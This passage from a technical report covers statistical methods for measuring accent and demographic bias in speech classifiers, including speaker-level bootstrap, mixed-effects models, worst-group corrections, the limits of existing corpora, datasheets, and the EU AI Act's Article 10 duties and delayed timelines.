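Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, compared the blockwise bootstrap with the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples single clips. They simulated two recognisers with word error rates of 10.0% and 9.5% on 3,000 clips, grouped in blocks of 30 like clips from 100 speakers. They then counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true difference of 0.5 percentage points, which a correct interval should do about 95% of the time.

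| Correlation within a block | Clips resampled | Blocks resampled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% | 94.7% |
| 0.05 | 78.1% | 95.2% |
| 0.2 | 54.4% | 94.7% |
| 0.4 | 41.2% | 95.9% |

With a correlation of 0.2, the intervals from blocks were 2.6 times as wide as those from clips. This matches the square root of the design effect, which is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. Liu and Peng's block intervals for the improvement from one recogniser to another were about 1.5 times as wide as clip intervals on real conversations and about twice as wide on real meetings.

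Published tests still resample clips rather than speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* computes its intervals for Fair-speech from 200 resamples of clips, although the dataset has about 45 clips per speaker. If the correlation between errors on clips from the same speaker (r) were 0.1, the correct intervals would be about 2.3 times as wide. The largest gap in the benchmark, 41.6% for Black speakers against 26.3% for white speakers with one recogniser, would still be clear. Whisper medium's gap, 12.4% against 9.9%, would become uncertain.

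When the bank compares two detectors, it should draw one set of speakers each time and test both detectors on it, because comparing two separate intervals would exaggerate the uncertainty. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026), on detecting lung disease from the voice, does this with its 67 participants.

Resampling by speaker is unreliable when a group has few speakers. L2-ARCTIC has four for each first language, which allows only 35 different resamples, too few for a trustworthy interval. If the detector flagged nobody in a group, every resample gives a rate of zero and the interval has no width, so the bank would need the calculation for low error rates instead. Resampling by speaker may also give wider intervals than necessary if a person's clips differ a lot from each other. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) estimates from the data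 which clips depend on each other, and on LibriSpeech its intervals fall between those of the other two methods in width.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model can estimate the effect of accent and adjust for other factors at the same time. Liu and colleagues use one for word errors:

log(expected errors) = log(words) + group effect + speaker effect + other factors

The model estimates the effects of group and of other factors, such as age or noise, directly, as "fixed" effects. The speaker effect is "random", which means the model treats the speakers as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much speakers in that population vary. This keeps a few unusual voices from being counted as a group effect. For a detector, the left side of the equation would be the log odds that a clip is flagged, and the equation would no longer include the number of words.

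In simulations, two groups had the same true error rate and 5,000 clips each. When each group had 100 speakers who varied a good deal, resampling clips produced a false "significant" difference 42.6% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a mixed-effects model.

They then applied both methods to LibriSpeech, dividing men's word error rate by women's:

| Test set | Speakers | Resampling clips | Mixed-effects model |
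|---|---|---|---|
| test-clean | 40 | 0.86 (0.76–0.97) | 0.88 (0.67–1.14) |
| test-other | 33 | 1.34 (1.23–1.46) | 1.28 (0.93–1.76) |

By the first method, the recogniser is significantly better for men on one test set and for women on the other. Under the model, neither difference is significant, because the sets have too few people. When Liu and colleagues also adjusted for the content of the sentences, the ratios moved to 1.01 and 1.19, so some of the apparent gap may come from which books the readers chose.

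The difference in width between these intervals implies an r of roughly 0.06 on test-clean and 0.15 on test-other, if the design effect explains it. Both values come from comparing a recogniser's word errors between men and women. A detector's r could well be higher, because a microphone that triggers it does so on every call.

The model treats speaker effects as following a bell curve on the log scale, which fits badly if a detector flags a few people nearly every time and most people never. Herron and colleagues remove anyone more than three standard deviations from the mean, since one odd recording can distort the results for a small group. This seems wrong for measuring a false positive rate, because it removes the people whom the detector harms most. Whoever builds the bank should listen to these speakers' recordings, correct faulty ones and keep the rest.

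### The worst group

The bank should also report the worst group's error rate, which an average doesn't show. That figure tends to be too high, because the tester picks the worst group after seeing the results, as in the comparison of 16 recognisers. The overestimate is smaller with more speakers. Suppose the detector has a true false positive rate of 10% for each of 15 accents, and the bank tests 20 people per accent with 10 clips each and an r of 0.2. The measured group rates will vary by about 3.5 points by chance, and the worst will typically be about 16%. With 100 people per accent, it would be about 13%.

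Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that the same problem affects the usual summaries of inequality between groups, including the difference between best and worst, their ratio and the variance. All are too high on average, especially with many small groups. A tester who compares a trait with 40 categories to one with 15 could conclude that the system is less fair on the first even when the true gaps are equal.

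They propose a correction for the variance, which subtracts the part that chance would produce:

corrected variance = variance of the group rates − average of the squared standard errors

An ordinary bootstrap of this corrected figure gives wrong intervals because the resampling adds a second round of chance variation, which also has to be subtracted. In a simulation with 100 groups of 50 people, all with a true accuracy of 80%, the 95% interval for the uncorrected variance never included the true value of zero in 1,000 runs. Subtracting one round did not help, but subtracting both gave intervals that included zero 99.7% of the time. On census data, a model that predicts people's income seemed to detect high earners at clearly different rates by age and race. After the correction, Lum and colleagues could not rule out that the rates were equal. For speech, the standard errors in the formula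 must be based on the number of speakers, or the correction will be too small.

The bank can also use simpler methods. It can pick the worst accent using half of the speakers and measure it on the rest, or it can shuffle the accent labels among speakers a few thousand times and record the worst group's error rate each time. If the real worst group's error rate is no higher than in most of the shuffles, the test has not shown a gap. For very small groups, *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) estimates the error from a regression across all the groups, and reports that this is more accurate than calculating each rate separately, even with fewer than 25 observations. The estimate for older Indian women, for example, would also draw on results for other older people, Indian speakers and women. This makes the estimate more stable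 but could understate a problem specific to that combination of traits.

A ratio between groups' error rates can also mislead because it is unstable when the reference group's rate is close to zero, as *InterBias-SV* (2026), a speaker verification benchmark, warns. If a detector flags 1 of 1,000 clips in one group and 4 of 1,000 in another, the ratio is 4, but one more false alarm in the first group would halve it. Reporting both rates with their intervals and the number of speakers avoids this.

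### What existing corpora can support

The bank may not need to record everything itself, but each existing corpus supports only some claims. Two in the table, Sonos and Fair-speech, contain commands to voice assistants and were made for comparing groups of speakers. According to *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026), Sonos has about 170,000 clips labelled for dialect, sex and age, and Fair-speech has 26,500 labelled for ethnicity, native-speaker status and socio-economic background, but not for dialect.

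| Corpus | Claims it can support | Claims it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | Accuracy on volunteers reading old books | Anything about a particular accent |
| Common Voice | Error by self-reported accent, for the larger accents, on short read sentences | That accent rather than equipment causes a gap |
| Spoken Wikipedia | Accuracy on long factual readings | Differences between English accents, unless someone labels the readers |
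| Speech Accent Archive | Differences between many first languages when everyone reads the same words | Accuracy on any other text |
| L2-ARCTIC | Which pronunciations lead to errors | The error rate for an accent, with four speakers each |
| ALLSSTAR | Differences between L1 and L2 speakers reading the same sentences | Differences between single first languages, with about five speakers each |
| OpenSLR-83 | Differences between regions of Britain and Ireland in read speech | Anything about L2 speakers |
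| EdAcc | Accuracy on conversations between friends in many accents | The effect of accent alone, since the conversations differ |
| Svarah | Accuracy on Indian English as a whole | Accuracy for most of its 19 first languages separately |
| Sonos | Differences between US regions when people give short commands | Accuracy on South Asian or East Asian accents |
| Fair-speech | Differences between ethnic groups in the United States | Accuracy for most first languages other than English |

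None of these datasets would be enough for the British bank. Common Voice comes closest in its range of accents, but its speakers are reading aloud rather than talking on the phone. The bank could play the clips through a telephone network to approximate its calls, test the classifier on them to find accents where it seems likely to make more errors, and then recruit people with those accents to make real calls.

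### Datasheets

A test result is hard to interpret without knowing how the recordings were made. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues adapted a general questionnaire, *Datasheets for Datasets*, to speech, and provided blank templates and completed examples. One question is whether the dataset's name accurately describes its contents. The name "Korean English Learners' Spoken Corpus" makes clear whose speech the corpus contains, but people may choose a corpus with a general name without realizing that it lacks the speakers they need. The datasheet also uses "linguistic subpopulations" for groups that differ in language, accent, dialect or speech impairment, so a corpus cannot count as diverse merely because it has many speakers of one variety.

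The most useful documentation for a test set lets a reader redo the calculations. It includes the number and effective number of speakers for each accent, the exact question used to obtain the accent labels, the source corpora, and any filter that removed clips, with the share it removed from each group. Staněk and colleagues recommend that makers of deepfake datasets disclose the source of their real speech, their demographic labels and how they made the fakes. None of the 39 datasets they examined had everything an unbiased test needs.

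Detailed documentation can conflict with privacy. A recording labelled with the speaker's accent, age and home town may identify them even without a name, especially in a small group. A datasheet can avoid much of this risk by publishing counts for each group instead of a row for each person.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act will make some of these practices legal duties for providers of high-risk AI systems. Their training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and reflect the place and setting of use. Providers must document where the data came from and how it was labelled, examine it for biases that could lead to discrimination, and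 identify gaps. These duties apply to test data even if the provider builds the system without training a model. According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers providers that put systems on the EU market, wherever the providers are based.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including evaluating job candidates and grading students, so it covers speech classifiers that do either. A dementia screen that counts as a medical device would probably come under the rules for AI in regulated products. The Annex does not name detectors of synthetic speech, so a bank's detector may fall outside it, but one that police use to judge whether a recording is reliable evidence would probably be covered.

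These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the EU amended the Act that summer. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists these delays as 16 and 12 months.

The amendment also added Article 4a on bias detection, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces. The article matters for accent tests because an accent can reveal someone's ethnic origin, which EU law treats as sensitive data. The original Article 10 allowed providers to process such data under strict conditions when they needed it to find and correct bias.

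Article 10 does not specify how many speakers a test set needs to be sufficiently representative. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, and a system that meets them is presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out, and the rest were still in development. Until they appear, a provider has to justify its own sample sizes. A provider that tested 20 people per accent could report a false positive rate for each group, but the intervals would be about ±6 percentage points or wider, so it would struggle to show that the rates are similar.
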